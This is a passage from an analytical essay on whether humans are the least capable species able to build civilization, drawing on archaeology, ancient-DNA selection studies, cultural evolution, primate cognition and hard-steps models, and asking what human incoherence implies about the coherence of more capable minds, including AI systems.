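That warm period, the last interglacial, ran from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* was already well over 150,000 years old. If the ice age was all that stopped people from farming, someone should have farmed then. Archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that period, or even of the tools people would have needed to live mainly on gathered plants.

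Although Richerson and colleagues provide the best support for the view that circumstances set the date, they lean towards lower ability as the reason people didn't farm in the interglacial. They think it very likely that these people were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing farming, because they still behaved in archaic ways. But we'd expect simple tools both from people with less able minds and from people with modern minds who had inherited few techniques. Also, in 2001 the usual date for the first anatomically modern humans was about 130,000 years ago, so the people of the interglacial seemed to belong to a new species. The Moroccan fossils have since more than doubled the known age of the species, though they don't show that its earliest members had modern minds.

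Climate may be part of the answer even in a warm period. Antarctic ice suggests that the previous four interglacials each began with a short, sharp warm peak, while the present one has been a long plateau. But some northern records show a stable stretch from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the present one, and carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years. Conditions then were probably worse than today's, but nobody has shown they were bad enough to rule out farming.

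Could there simply have been too few people? Richerson and colleagues use a standard formula for a population that grows quickly at first and slows as it fills the land:

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*z*(1 − *z*₀) / (*z*₀(1 − *z*))]

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful, *z*₀ is the share of the land's capacity that the population fills at the start, and *t* is the number of years it takes to fill a share *z*. If 10,000 people start in an Old World with room for 100 million hunter-gatherers, and *r* is 1%, they fill 99% of that room in about 1,400 years, so 15,000 years was plenty. If there were still too few people, it was because the land could feed only a few with the techniques they had, so the shortage has to be explained by climate or technique.

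Missing techniques seem at least as good an explanation as missing ability, because people of undoubted ability have since gone without farming in similar conditions. Australians and Californians had more than 11,000 years of stable climate and hadn't started farming when Europeans arrived. In Japan, the Jōmon people lived in settled villages with plenty of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but intensive farming arrived only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland. There were also fewer places for farming to begin during the last interglacial, because *Homo sapiens* lived mostly in Africa then, and only one of the seven well-understood centres where farming began is in sub-Saharan Africa.

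So the interglacial is a weak test. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that people 125,000 years ago had or lacked the ability. If she gives able people a 50% chance of starting to farm in that warm period, their failure to do so should lower her confidence in their ability from 50% to 33%. If she gives them only a 20% chance, it should fall to 44%. Either way, farming may still have begun more than 100,000 years after people became capable of it.

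### Selection since farming began

Ancient DNA can show how quickly genes connected with ability may change, which affects how much a given delay matters. It can't yet show how able the people of the last interglacial were.

The largest study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. It tested whether each gene variant had become steadily more or less common in a way that migration and chance could not explain. It also calculated polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the average score for years of schooling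 by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years is about 30 times the average rate at which fossil brains grew. Taken at face value, it would put the average early farmer at about the 23rd percentile of people today. That undermines the assumption that people today have the same minds as those who started civilization. The threshold claim could also still be true, since ability might have had to keep rising after the first farms before anyone could build cities.

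The result can't support so strong a conclusion. As Akbari and colleagues point out, school years and test scores had no meaning in preliterate villages, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants that raise these scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people store fat. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume. The schooling trend also appeared when they took the variants' weights from studies of East Asians, which makes it less likely that ancient migrations within Europe produced it by accident. Family studies, which guard against the same problem, gave weaker support.

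The evidence is also regional. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* finds a similar rise in a score for general cognition, but again in West Eurasians, and probably in many of the same skeletons. People in Mexico and the Andes also built cities, but without comparable scores for them, nobody can say whether rising ability contributed. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) have begun to study selection more widely in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, which covers 7,244 people from five regions and finds that many signals of selection are shared between regions. None of this is a basis for ranking living populations, because the scores track change over time within one region.

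The recent rate also cannot have held for long, because over 300,000 years it would add up to 22 standard deviations. Akbari and colleagues note that steady selection on this scale over tens of thousands of years should have left many fixed genetic differences between populations, but there are hardly any. Either selection kept changing direction or it has become stronger since farming began. The anthropologist Hawks argues for an acceleration in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. Either way, a long delay before farming could have added much less ability than the recent rate suggests.

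### How long is 300,000 years?

Supporters of the threshold claim can accept all of this and still argue that, on an evolutionary timescale, humans built a civilization almost as soon as they could. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and a delay of 300,000 years is less than a thousandth of that.

Critics could argue for a longer delay. If climate was the obstacle, earlier species of *Homo* may also have had enough ability, and ice ages have recurred in cycles of just under 100,000 years for the last million years. But even a delay of a million years would be only 0.2% of the history of animal brains.

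The reply helps Bostrom, whose argument only requires humans to be near the minimum ability for civilization compared with how much higher ability could go. But the reply still assumes that human ability rose slowly in the time before civilization.

Comparing 300,000 years with 500 million doesn't show whether people find civilization hard, so it can't support the claim that human incoherence comes from a lack of spare ability. A girl who can swim 30 lengths and needs 25 for a badge is close to the minimum by a dolphin's standards, but she isn't struggling at length 25. The timing argument seemed to show that people do find civilization hard, because it assumed they started as soon as they were able to. If they were in fact waiting for a better climate, they may have had ability to spare, and evidence that civilization strains human minds has to come from how people think and decide.

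## What kind of ability the threshold measures

The meaning of the threshold claim depends on which abilities civilization requires. Humans might be barely capable of civilization because they reason poorly on their own, or because they are bad at passing on what they learn. Civilization might also depend on so many different abilities that no species counts as the least capable. Of these possibilities, only poor reasoning would directly explain human incoherence.

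In Salamon's version of the claim, which is about individual reasoning, the least capable species is one whose members can only just work out what a civilization needs. They would also be incoherent, because keeping one's choices consistent takes memory and reasoning. The woman who paid £30 to end up with her old flat had only three flats to compare. With 20 flats, there are 190 pairs to compare and 1,140 sets of three in which preferences could form a cycle.

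Few people work out for themselves the techniques they live by. A cook may boil kidney beans hard because her mother did, without knowing that undercooked ones are poisonous. If civilization depends mostly on habits like hers, the ability needed to build it may be the ability to learn such habits from others.

### Henrich's case for shared knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. He thinks that without this knowledge, individual humans would not be much more intelligent than apes.

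Henrich explains large human brains by a feedback loop. Once a group knows how to cook, hunt and make special tools, a child who learns well has a big advantage. Selection then favours better learners with bigger brains, who add to what the group knows. The hard part is starting the loop, because a big brain is of little use when there is little to learn, and a group without big brains can't build up much worth learning. He guesses, and admits he is speculating, that life on the ground solved this problem for human ancestors. It freed their hands, made it easier to find tools that others had left behind, and pushed them into larger groups for protection from predators. Males and females also began to form lasting pairs, so children had more relatives to learn from, and more to feed them, while they slowly grew up.

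If Henrich is right, other species may lack a civilization because they never entered the loop, not because they reason too poorly. The least capable species able to build one would then be one that learns just well enough for its knowledge to grow rather than be lost.

Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the techniques it inherits and combines old techniques to invent new ones, equal to 6% of the number it inherited. The stock then grows by 1% per generation, and over 480 generations, roughly the time since farming began, it becomes almost 120 times as large. If each generation adds only 4%, the stock shrinks by 1% per generation, and more than 99% of it is gone after the same time. The small difference in ability that separates these outcomes could be in memory, teaching or patience.

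This kind of ability has much less to do with coherence. A species might lose knowledge because its members die young, even if each member's goals never change. Copying may even make people less coherent. Someone who copies customs from many people without knowing the reasons for them will probably end up with some that conflict, and a better copier would pick up more of these conflicting customs.

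### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans are special mainly because they learn from each other, young children should be much like apes at most things but far better at social learning. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They all did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks covered copying, communication and understanding what others see or intend.

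| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

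Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that the results don't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. The equal scores on physical tasks are hard to explain if humans have a uniform advantage.

But the social result depends heavily on the copying task, which makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from about 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes, all except the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would bring it closer to reasoning.

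Age also complicates the comparison, because the toddlers tied with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Herrmann and colleagues think human adults owe most of their further skills to culture, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of them. But tests on toddlers can't show how much of the later gain comes from culture and how much from brain growth.

The tests may also be too insensitive to detect differences in reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that they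 reason equally well.

Apes are not helpless at social tasks either. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object to be, before that person acted, even though the chimpanzees knew the object was gone. So they seem to have at least some grasp of what others believe, despite copying so little.

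### Did the Tasmanians lose their skills?

Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. In 1971 the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the islanders' culture then slowly declined until Europeans arrived. Henrich thinks the decline happened because there were too few people left to learn from. If so, the ability to sustain technology is partly a property of the population, and a group of people with fully human brains can fall below the threshold.

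In his model, each learner copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most learners do worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or talent. If their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the expected skill of the best learner changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* is the most common shortfall from the expert's skill, *β* measures how widely learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. To keep a skill, a population needs at least *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners. A skill whose *α* is seven times *β* needs about 600 learners, and a harder one whose *α* is nine times *β* needs about 4,500. An island with 1,000 learners would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

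*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and its application to Tasmania. In small societies, children seem to learn mainly from their parents. If everyone in the model copies a parent instead of the best expert, population size no longer affects the outcome. A shrinking population could also practise more, or accept catching slightly fewer fish instead of giving up its nets.

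Their evidence from the island itself is even more damaging to the model, which predicts that hard skills should be lost first. The only kind of tool the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is the bone point, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one only took breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They continued to weave baskets and build seaworthy bark canoes, both of which are harder to make.

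Comparisons between societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a 2013 study that Collard worked on, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause. Only two support an effect of population size, and four found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes another objection, that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies.

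The answer also depends on what counts as complex. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) tried a definition from the economist Herbert Simon, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. They found that population size mattered much less under this definition.

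Vaesen had earlier been more favorable to Henrich's model. His 2012 paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model largely held up under different assumptions. After the 2016 criticism, Henrich and his colleagues objected that the critics had ignored research linking population size to innovation. The two sides still disagree sharply, and the critics called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the full title of their response, *Reply to Henrich et al*.

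An experiment with paper planes suggests that larger numbers can even hinder progress. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Of these groups, only those who saw one person's work made planes that flew further over successive generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. Having more planes to study may have overloaded people's memories. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), who ran the experiment, accept in *Reply to Martens* that larger groups might do better if people could tell whom to copy. Paper planes are much simpler than an island's whole technology, but the result suggests that a group can use only as much knowledge as its members can take in.

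The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that population size matters. But neither side thinks the islanders became less intelligent, which is another reason not to infer low intelligence from the simple tools of the last interglacial.

### Culture still needs able individuals

Shared knowledge can't fully explain the difference between humans and apes, because apes also learn from one another. Groups of chimpanzees have their own traditions, but none has kept building on earlier techniques as humans have. With their present genes, they presumably never will, however many of them live together, so something about individual apes must limit them. The chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people, and still scored only 10% on copying.

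The ability to learn from others may also be inseparable from the ability to reason alone. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) finds support among great apes for the claims that sustaining a culture takes intelligence and that culture makes animals more intelligent. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The difference fits the idea that selection for social learning also improves individual learning. If that happened in humans, a species barely able to sustain culture might be weak at reasoning too, which partly restores the connection with incoherence.

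This question also comes up in Yudkowsky's disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about how suddenly AI will overtake people. Christiano expects a slightly worse system to come before any very powerful one. Yudkowsky replies that *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, also came before modern humans.

People who share Henrich's view object that better brains were not the main reason for the human leap. They see the start of cumulative culture as a one-time gain of the kind Yudkowsky considered in 2013. They think an AI that gathered knowledge slightly faster than people would be like a brilliant professor, useful to the human economy but unable to found its own civilization.

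Their opponents can accept all of this about human history and still expect AI to leap ahead. Much of what slows human culture is biological. People learn less easily as they age, they need sleep, and when they die someone else has to learn everything again. A machine could run many copies of itself and need not age. This argument seems right, if incomplete, and it makes the forecast depend less on whether individual reasoning or culture explains the human past.

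*How Smart Are Humans?*, an openly speculative forum post, takes the cultural view further. It suggests that humans may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates and that most of their advantage may come from language. It speculates that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it. If so, AI might produce geniuses but nothing godlike, because language too would be a one-time gain.

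A commenter replies that the timing argument also applies to culture, since humans would have built civilization sooner if they'd had a better version of whatever gave them their advantage. Like Yudkowsky's point about how badly people pass on knowledge, this is a good argument that minds could share knowledge better than humans do, but minds that share it perfectly could still have unsteady goals.

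### A sharp threshold or a slope

Some writers on AI risk share the idea behind *Schild's Ladder*, that any mind past a certain threshold can in principle understand anything. They think a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and compare this to Turing completeness, a computer's ability to imitate any other computer. A mind with general intelligence can form ideas about anything and use them to make plans. People do this by grouping details into larger ideas. They think of thousands of traders as a market, for example, and a long series of chess moves as a strategy.

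In the novel this idea implies a ceiling, but these writers use it to argue that an AI system that crosses the threshold will soon be far beyond it. They think humans took so long to build a civilization after crossing it because general reasoning is weak in a mind that has only just crossed, and older instincts still control most of its behaviour.

That would give premise 2 a mechanism, and it resembles Salamon's view that abstract reasoning has little influence on what people do. Minds further past the threshold would be more coherent because reasoning would have more control over their behavior. But this follows only if the reasoning part has stable goals, and being able to understand anything doesn't guarantee that it does.

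Critics of the sharp threshold point out that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Some extremely simple systems meet it, and ordinary computers met it decades ago without becoming intelligent, even when given a general method of planning. People can reliably follow only a few dozen steps in their heads. Supporters answer that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a mind must also be able to plan with whatever new ideas it forms. This answer makes the comparison with Turing completeness less useful, because the sharp threshold then depends on a kind of planning that nobody has precisely defined.

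A gradual change in minds can also produce a sudden change in results. In the example of inherited techniques, raising the rate of invention from 4% to 6% turned steady loss into steady growth, though nothing special happened to anyone's mind at 5%. Humans could be just past a sharp threshold for culture while their reasoning ability is at an ordinary point on a gradual scale. In that case, there would be no particular level above theirs at which incoherence should disappear.

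### Minds that no single scale can rank

Calling humans the least capable species able to build civilization assumes that minds can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single ranking would be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and nothing settles how much each should count, so two similarly plausible scoring systems could give the same mind very different scores. People who design intelligence tests tend to leave out tasks that humans can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

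Even without a single scale of ability, a species can be at the minimum if any reduction in the abilities involved would leave it unable to build a civilization. But very different species could meet that description. Suppose civilization requires a combined score of 12 for reasoning and teaching, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A species that scores 8 for reasoning and 4 for teaching is at the minimum, and so is one with those scores reversed. Neither is the less capable of the two, but the species with weaker reasoning would have more trouble keeping its choices consistent. We couldn't infer which of these species humans resemble just from knowing that humans are at the minimum.

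The objection weakens the idea of headroom less. A mind that is better than another at everything is more capable overall, however we weight each ability. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this case, since it describes a mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems are much more likely to be far better than people at some things and worse at others. AI systems could, for example, be less coherent than people.

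If AI systems work in unfamiliar ways, their incoherence will also be harder to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which image-recognition programs responded consistently to features that people can't see. Such programs seem erratic because changes too small for people to notice can make them label a photograph wrongly. An AI system's goals might likewise look unsteady to people who have misunderstood what it is responding to.

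### Starting with the products of culture

The threshold claim is about a species that had to invent farming, writing and science for itself. An AI system trained on human writing starts with the results. It may be able to explain how to rotate crops, but that doesn't show whether it could have discovered crop rotation in a world without books. It might have much less or much more ability than the first farmers needed.

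Children start with the products of culture too. But their ancestors built a civilization without a written record to learn from, which shows that humans as a group are above the minimum. AI systems trained on human writing have no such history. One way to test whether they are above the minimum would be to train a population of systems without any human writing and see whether they accumulate knowledge over many generations. This test would measure only their capacity for cumulative culture, and a system could do badly on it while reasoning better than any human.

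Nobody knows where such a system falls relative to the human minimum, so we can't use its position to explain why it contradicts itself. It might be struggling as a mind near the minimum would, or it might be far above the minimum and have learned its contradictions from training data written by millions of people.

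## What can be inferred from one lineage

Humans are the only minds known to have built a civilization from nothing. Their history shows roughly how coherent one species is at one level of ability, but not how coherence changes as ability rises above the minimum needed to build a civilization. To learn that, we would need at least two civilization-building species at different levels above that minimum.

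Suppose Tom thinks that, above the minimum ability needed to build a civilization, coherence might rise with ability, stay level, or fall, and he gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. (All the numbers here are invented.) He also accepts that humans are near the minimum. If coherence rises or stays level, he thinks the first species to build a civilization has a 0.90 chance of being incoherent. He uses the same number for both hypotheses because they differ only about more capable minds. If coherence falls, he raises the chance to 0.95, since a species even slightly above the minimum would then be somewhat less coherent.

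Tom then sees that humans are incoherent. He multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then divides each product by the sum of all three. The last two rows of the table show the results if he instead thought humans were far above the minimum.

| | Coherence rises | Stays level | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of incoherence near the minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
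| **Probability after seeing incoherent humans** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **0.35** |
| Chance of incoherence far above the minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Probability if humans were far above it** | **0.17** | **0.39** | **0.43** |

If humans are near the minimum capability needed to build civilization, their incoherence gives little reason to doubt that coherence rises with capability. This weak conclusion depends on the threshold claim, because if humans were far above the minimum, their incoherence would be a good reason for doubt.

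But the strong conclusion gains no support, since the probability that coherence rises falls slightly, from 33.3% to 32.7%. If Tom learned of a second species that was coherent and far above the minimum, the same assumptions would raise that probability to about 84%. Without a second species, people who want to estimate how coherence changes with capability have to rely on comparisons among animals, people or organizations.

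### The threshold claim rests on one case too

If supporters of the threshold claim raise this objection against others, it applies to their own argument too. The delay and the rate of gain that limit human overshoot both come from the human lineage. The minimum also comes from that lineage, because people mostly infer it from the date when humans began to farm.

The argument that humans are near the minimum because they built a civilization soon after reaching it can easily become circular. It does so if the only evidence that they reached the minimum recently is that civilization began recently. Avoiding this requires separate evidence of when the ability arrived. Skulls, tools and the settlement of distant continents are consistent with dates from about 50,000 to 300,000 years ago, and perhaps earlier.

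Still, one case can support some conclusions. A doctor can tell from one patient whether he has a fever, but not whether fevers get worse with age. Human overshoot is a fact about humans, so human evidence, however poor, is the right kind of evidence for it. Claims about the slope describe how ability and coherence are related across many minds, so the objection weakens them much more. It also weakens the general claim that any species building the first civilization on its planet will *usually* be near the minimum. If most such species wait 50 million years for a suitable climate, humans are unusual, and we could not tell this from their history.

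*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan about life on other planets. Mayr argued that intelligence must be unlikely, since only one of about 50 billion species on Earth evolved it. Sagan replied that a result can be likely if many paths lead to it, even when each path is unlikely. He added that if we can fairly extrapolate from Earth, we should treat it as an average planet, and if we can't, Mayr's argument fails too.

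Sagan's dilemma also applies to arguments about coherence. Someone who won't extrapolate from humans to other minds can't infer from human incoherence that capable AI will be incoherent, or from humans being near the minimum capability needed to build a civilization that other species that build one would be near it too.

### Observer selection

People can ask how civilizations begin only because one began here. On a planet where no species is capable enough to build one, nobody can notice its absence. This bias, in which only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them, is called observer selection.

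*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both scenarios, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so we can't tell which scenario is real just from the fact that humans evolved.

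The timing argument seems to survive observer selection, which guarantees that we will find ourselves above the minimum but not that we will be only slightly above it. Similarly, a fishing net with holes 10 cm wide catches only fish longer than 10 cm, but whether the typical fish in the catch is 11 cm or 40 cm long depends on what lives in the lake.

If more able species are much rarer than less able ones, a typical species that can build civilization is only just able to. Suppose the number of species halves with each extra unit of ability. Then half of all species above the minimum are within one unit of it, and three quarters are within two, wherever the minimum is. This supports the threshold claim without relying on the date of farming. But nobody knows how large the unit is. It could be as small as the difference between two cousins or as large as that between a chimpanzee and a person.

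Observer selection weakens one part of the timing argument, the assumption that the last evolutionary step was small. Biologists have good reasons to think that sudden large gains in ability are extremely rare. But suppose that small steps lead to a civilization on only one planet in a trillion, because species usually get stuck along the way, while a sudden large gain leads to one on one planet in a billion. Large gains would then produce 1,000 civilizations for every one produced by small steps, and nearly all civilizations would come from species well above the minimum ability. The general rarity of large gains is therefore not enough to show that the last human step was small. That would take evidence about the human lineage in particular, and the fossil record, with its disputed mix of gradual growth and sudden changes, gives only moderate support for small steps.

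Philosophers also disagree about whether our existence is itself evidence that intelligent life is common. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour possible universes in proportion to how many observers they contain. If one universe has 10 civilizations like ours and another has 10 billion, and they are otherwise equally plausible, the second is a billion times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but that it does so almost before anyone looks at the evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the assumption also makes it practically certain that the universe is enormous, whatever astronomers find.

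In any case, the assumption wouldn't settle how far humans are above the minimum. It favours theories on which civilizations are common, but these could be common either because small steps often succeed or because large steps happen often.

### How improbable steps are spaced in time

Evidence from the human lineage would at least narrow the possibilities if it showed how improbable the last step to civilization was. The best-known attempt to infer probabilities from a single history is the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983.

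Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable for complex life, so humans appeared rather late in the time available. Carter found it odd that the time humans took to evolve is so similar to the time Earth stays habitable, because how long a star burns has no obvious connection to how fast life evolves. If intelligent life usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If the two times were usually about equal, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred to think that intelligent life usually takes far longer, in which case most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to produce them late.

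In his model, intelligent life requires a series of steps, some of which are hard, meaning that each takes longer on average than the planet remains habitable. If a step takes a trillion years on average, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in a window of 5 billion years. The same is true if it takes a quadrillion. On a planet where *n* hard steps all happened in time, their dates are therefore like *n* points scattered at random over the window, and they divide it into *n* + 1 stretches with the same average length:

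average time for each hard step = *T* / (*n* + 1)

Here *T* is the length of the window. The chance that all the steps happen in time is roughly

*P* = *T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the average waits. Take two steps with average waits of 100 billion and 10,000 billion years. Only about one planet in 80,000 would complete both in 5 billion years. On those planets, each step would take about 1.7 billion years on average, even though one is 100 times harder than the other. An easy step just takes its usual time.

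*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each takes far longer on average than a lifetime. Cancer is still common because a body has about 30 trillion cells, and the risk of cancer rises with age in the way the mathematics predicts.

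Cancer researchers have millions of patients, but we know of only one inhabited planet. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating certain stretches of Earth's history as typical. Using the 1.1 billion years still to come gives about four hard steps, and using the 0.4 billion years before life appeared gives about 12. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six. The first two estimates differ by a factor of three, which is about what one would expect from a single history.

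### Two readings of Earth's history

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reverse the method by choosing the steps in advance and using the dates to estimate how long each one takes on average. Their steps are the origins of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. They start by treating every order of magnitude from minutes to 10 billion billion years as equally likely for each average wait. Then they correct for the fact that nobody would exist to do the calculation if any step had failed.

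The dates rule out very short waits but not very long ones, because observers always look back on a planet where each step happened in time. In a three-step version that leaves out sex, about 94% of the final probability falls on rates at which an Earth-like planet has less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligent life.

Part of that result comes from their starting assumptions, which already put about half of the probability there. To give even a 10% probability to the view that such planets have better than a 10% chance, they would have to assume from the start that no step takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They think such a low limit would be unreasonable, which may be true, but we can't determine that from the fossils.

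Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that the timing of evolution depended on the environment instead. People need a little over half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Open fires need almost 90% of today's level. Humans would then have appeared late because suitable conditions arose late, and Carter's coincidence could be explained without improbable events.

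An event that seems to have happened only once may not have been improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have taken over the available resources and kept others from following. Or the event may have happened several times, with only one lineage leaving recognisable traces.

Their example of lost traces is the origin of the structures that plants and algae use for photosynthesis. Many biologists thought a complex cell had acquired these directly from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had died out in the distant past, nobody would have known about this second case.

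Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen explanation, in which the later steps couldn't happen until there was enough oxygen. They found fast rates more plausible under this assumption, but still put over 60% of the probability on chances below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. So the choice between the two depends largely on how likely someone thought extremely long waits were before looking at any fossils.

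### Was the last step hard?

Neither paper isolates the step from clever animals to civilization, which matters most for the threshold claim. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the rise of intelligence as a single transition that began over a billion years ago with the first sexually reproducing organisms, or earlier in some versions. Any step between red algae and writing could account for a very long average wait for that transition. They suggest one way the last part could have been hard. If language depends on a particular combination of gene variants that are useless on their own, natural selection couldn't have favoured them one at a time.

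Mills and colleagues doubt that the origin of humans was a hard step. They argue that other animals have nearly all the relevant abilities to some degree, including tool use, abstraction and learning across generations. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives, and that humans then drove the others to extinction. But they don't ask how likely a species with such intelligence is to start farming.

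Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the two truly hard thresholds were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. They treat writing as a later aid to language, not part of the threshold, which implies that the hard part was over long before the first city. Their central claim is a conjecture backed by game theory, and they don't estimate how long the language step should take.

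The timing of civilization gives a rough test of whether the last step, from ape to civilization, was hard in Carter's sense. Suppose apes clever enough to be a starting point had existed for 20 million years before civilization, and Earth will stay habitable for another billion. If the step were hard, it would be equally likely to happen at any point in those 1,020 million years, so the chance of it happening within the first 20 million would be only about 2%. If the step usually took about 10 million years, the chance would be about 86%. This is fairly strong evidence that the step was not hard.

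However, the result depends on the starting point. If any land vertebrate could have been the starting point, the period to count is about 340 million years, and a hard step had a 25% chance of happening this early. The test is evidence against a hard step after apes appeared, but very little evidence against one between the first amphibians and the first apes.

We also can't infer a step's size from its improbability. A one-in-a-billion mutation might add less ability than a common one. If the last step was easy and gradual, several lineages could have been approaching the minimum at the same time, and the first to pass it would probably have passed it narrowly. The ladder that Mills and colleagues describe fits this picture, as does Bostrom's remark that humans fill their niche because they got there first. If the last step was a rare combination of code and interpreter, there is much less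 reason to expect a narrow margin.

### Neanderthals, crows and octopuses

Neanderthals are the most obvious candidates for a second case, since their brains were about as large as ours. If they too were close to the minimum ability needed to build civilization, that is some evidence against an unlikely step that happened only in our lineage. But they shared most of their evolutionary history with us, so any luck before the split counts only once. They never farmed, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction, so we don't know what they would have done with a stable climate and no competitors. We can also learn very little from stone tools and bones about whether an individual Neanderthal's choices were consistent from one month to the next.

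Crows, dolphins and octopuses are more independent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm, so complex cognition must have evolved separately in each line. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain why a second instance is so informative. If a transition takes *β* years on average, the chance that it happens again within *τ* years is

1 − *e*^(−*τ*/*β*)

If complex cognition took a trillion years on average to evolve from a worm, the chance of a second case within 500 million years would be about one in 2,000. Complex cognition evolved several times, so it is very unlikely that getting there from a worm was hard.

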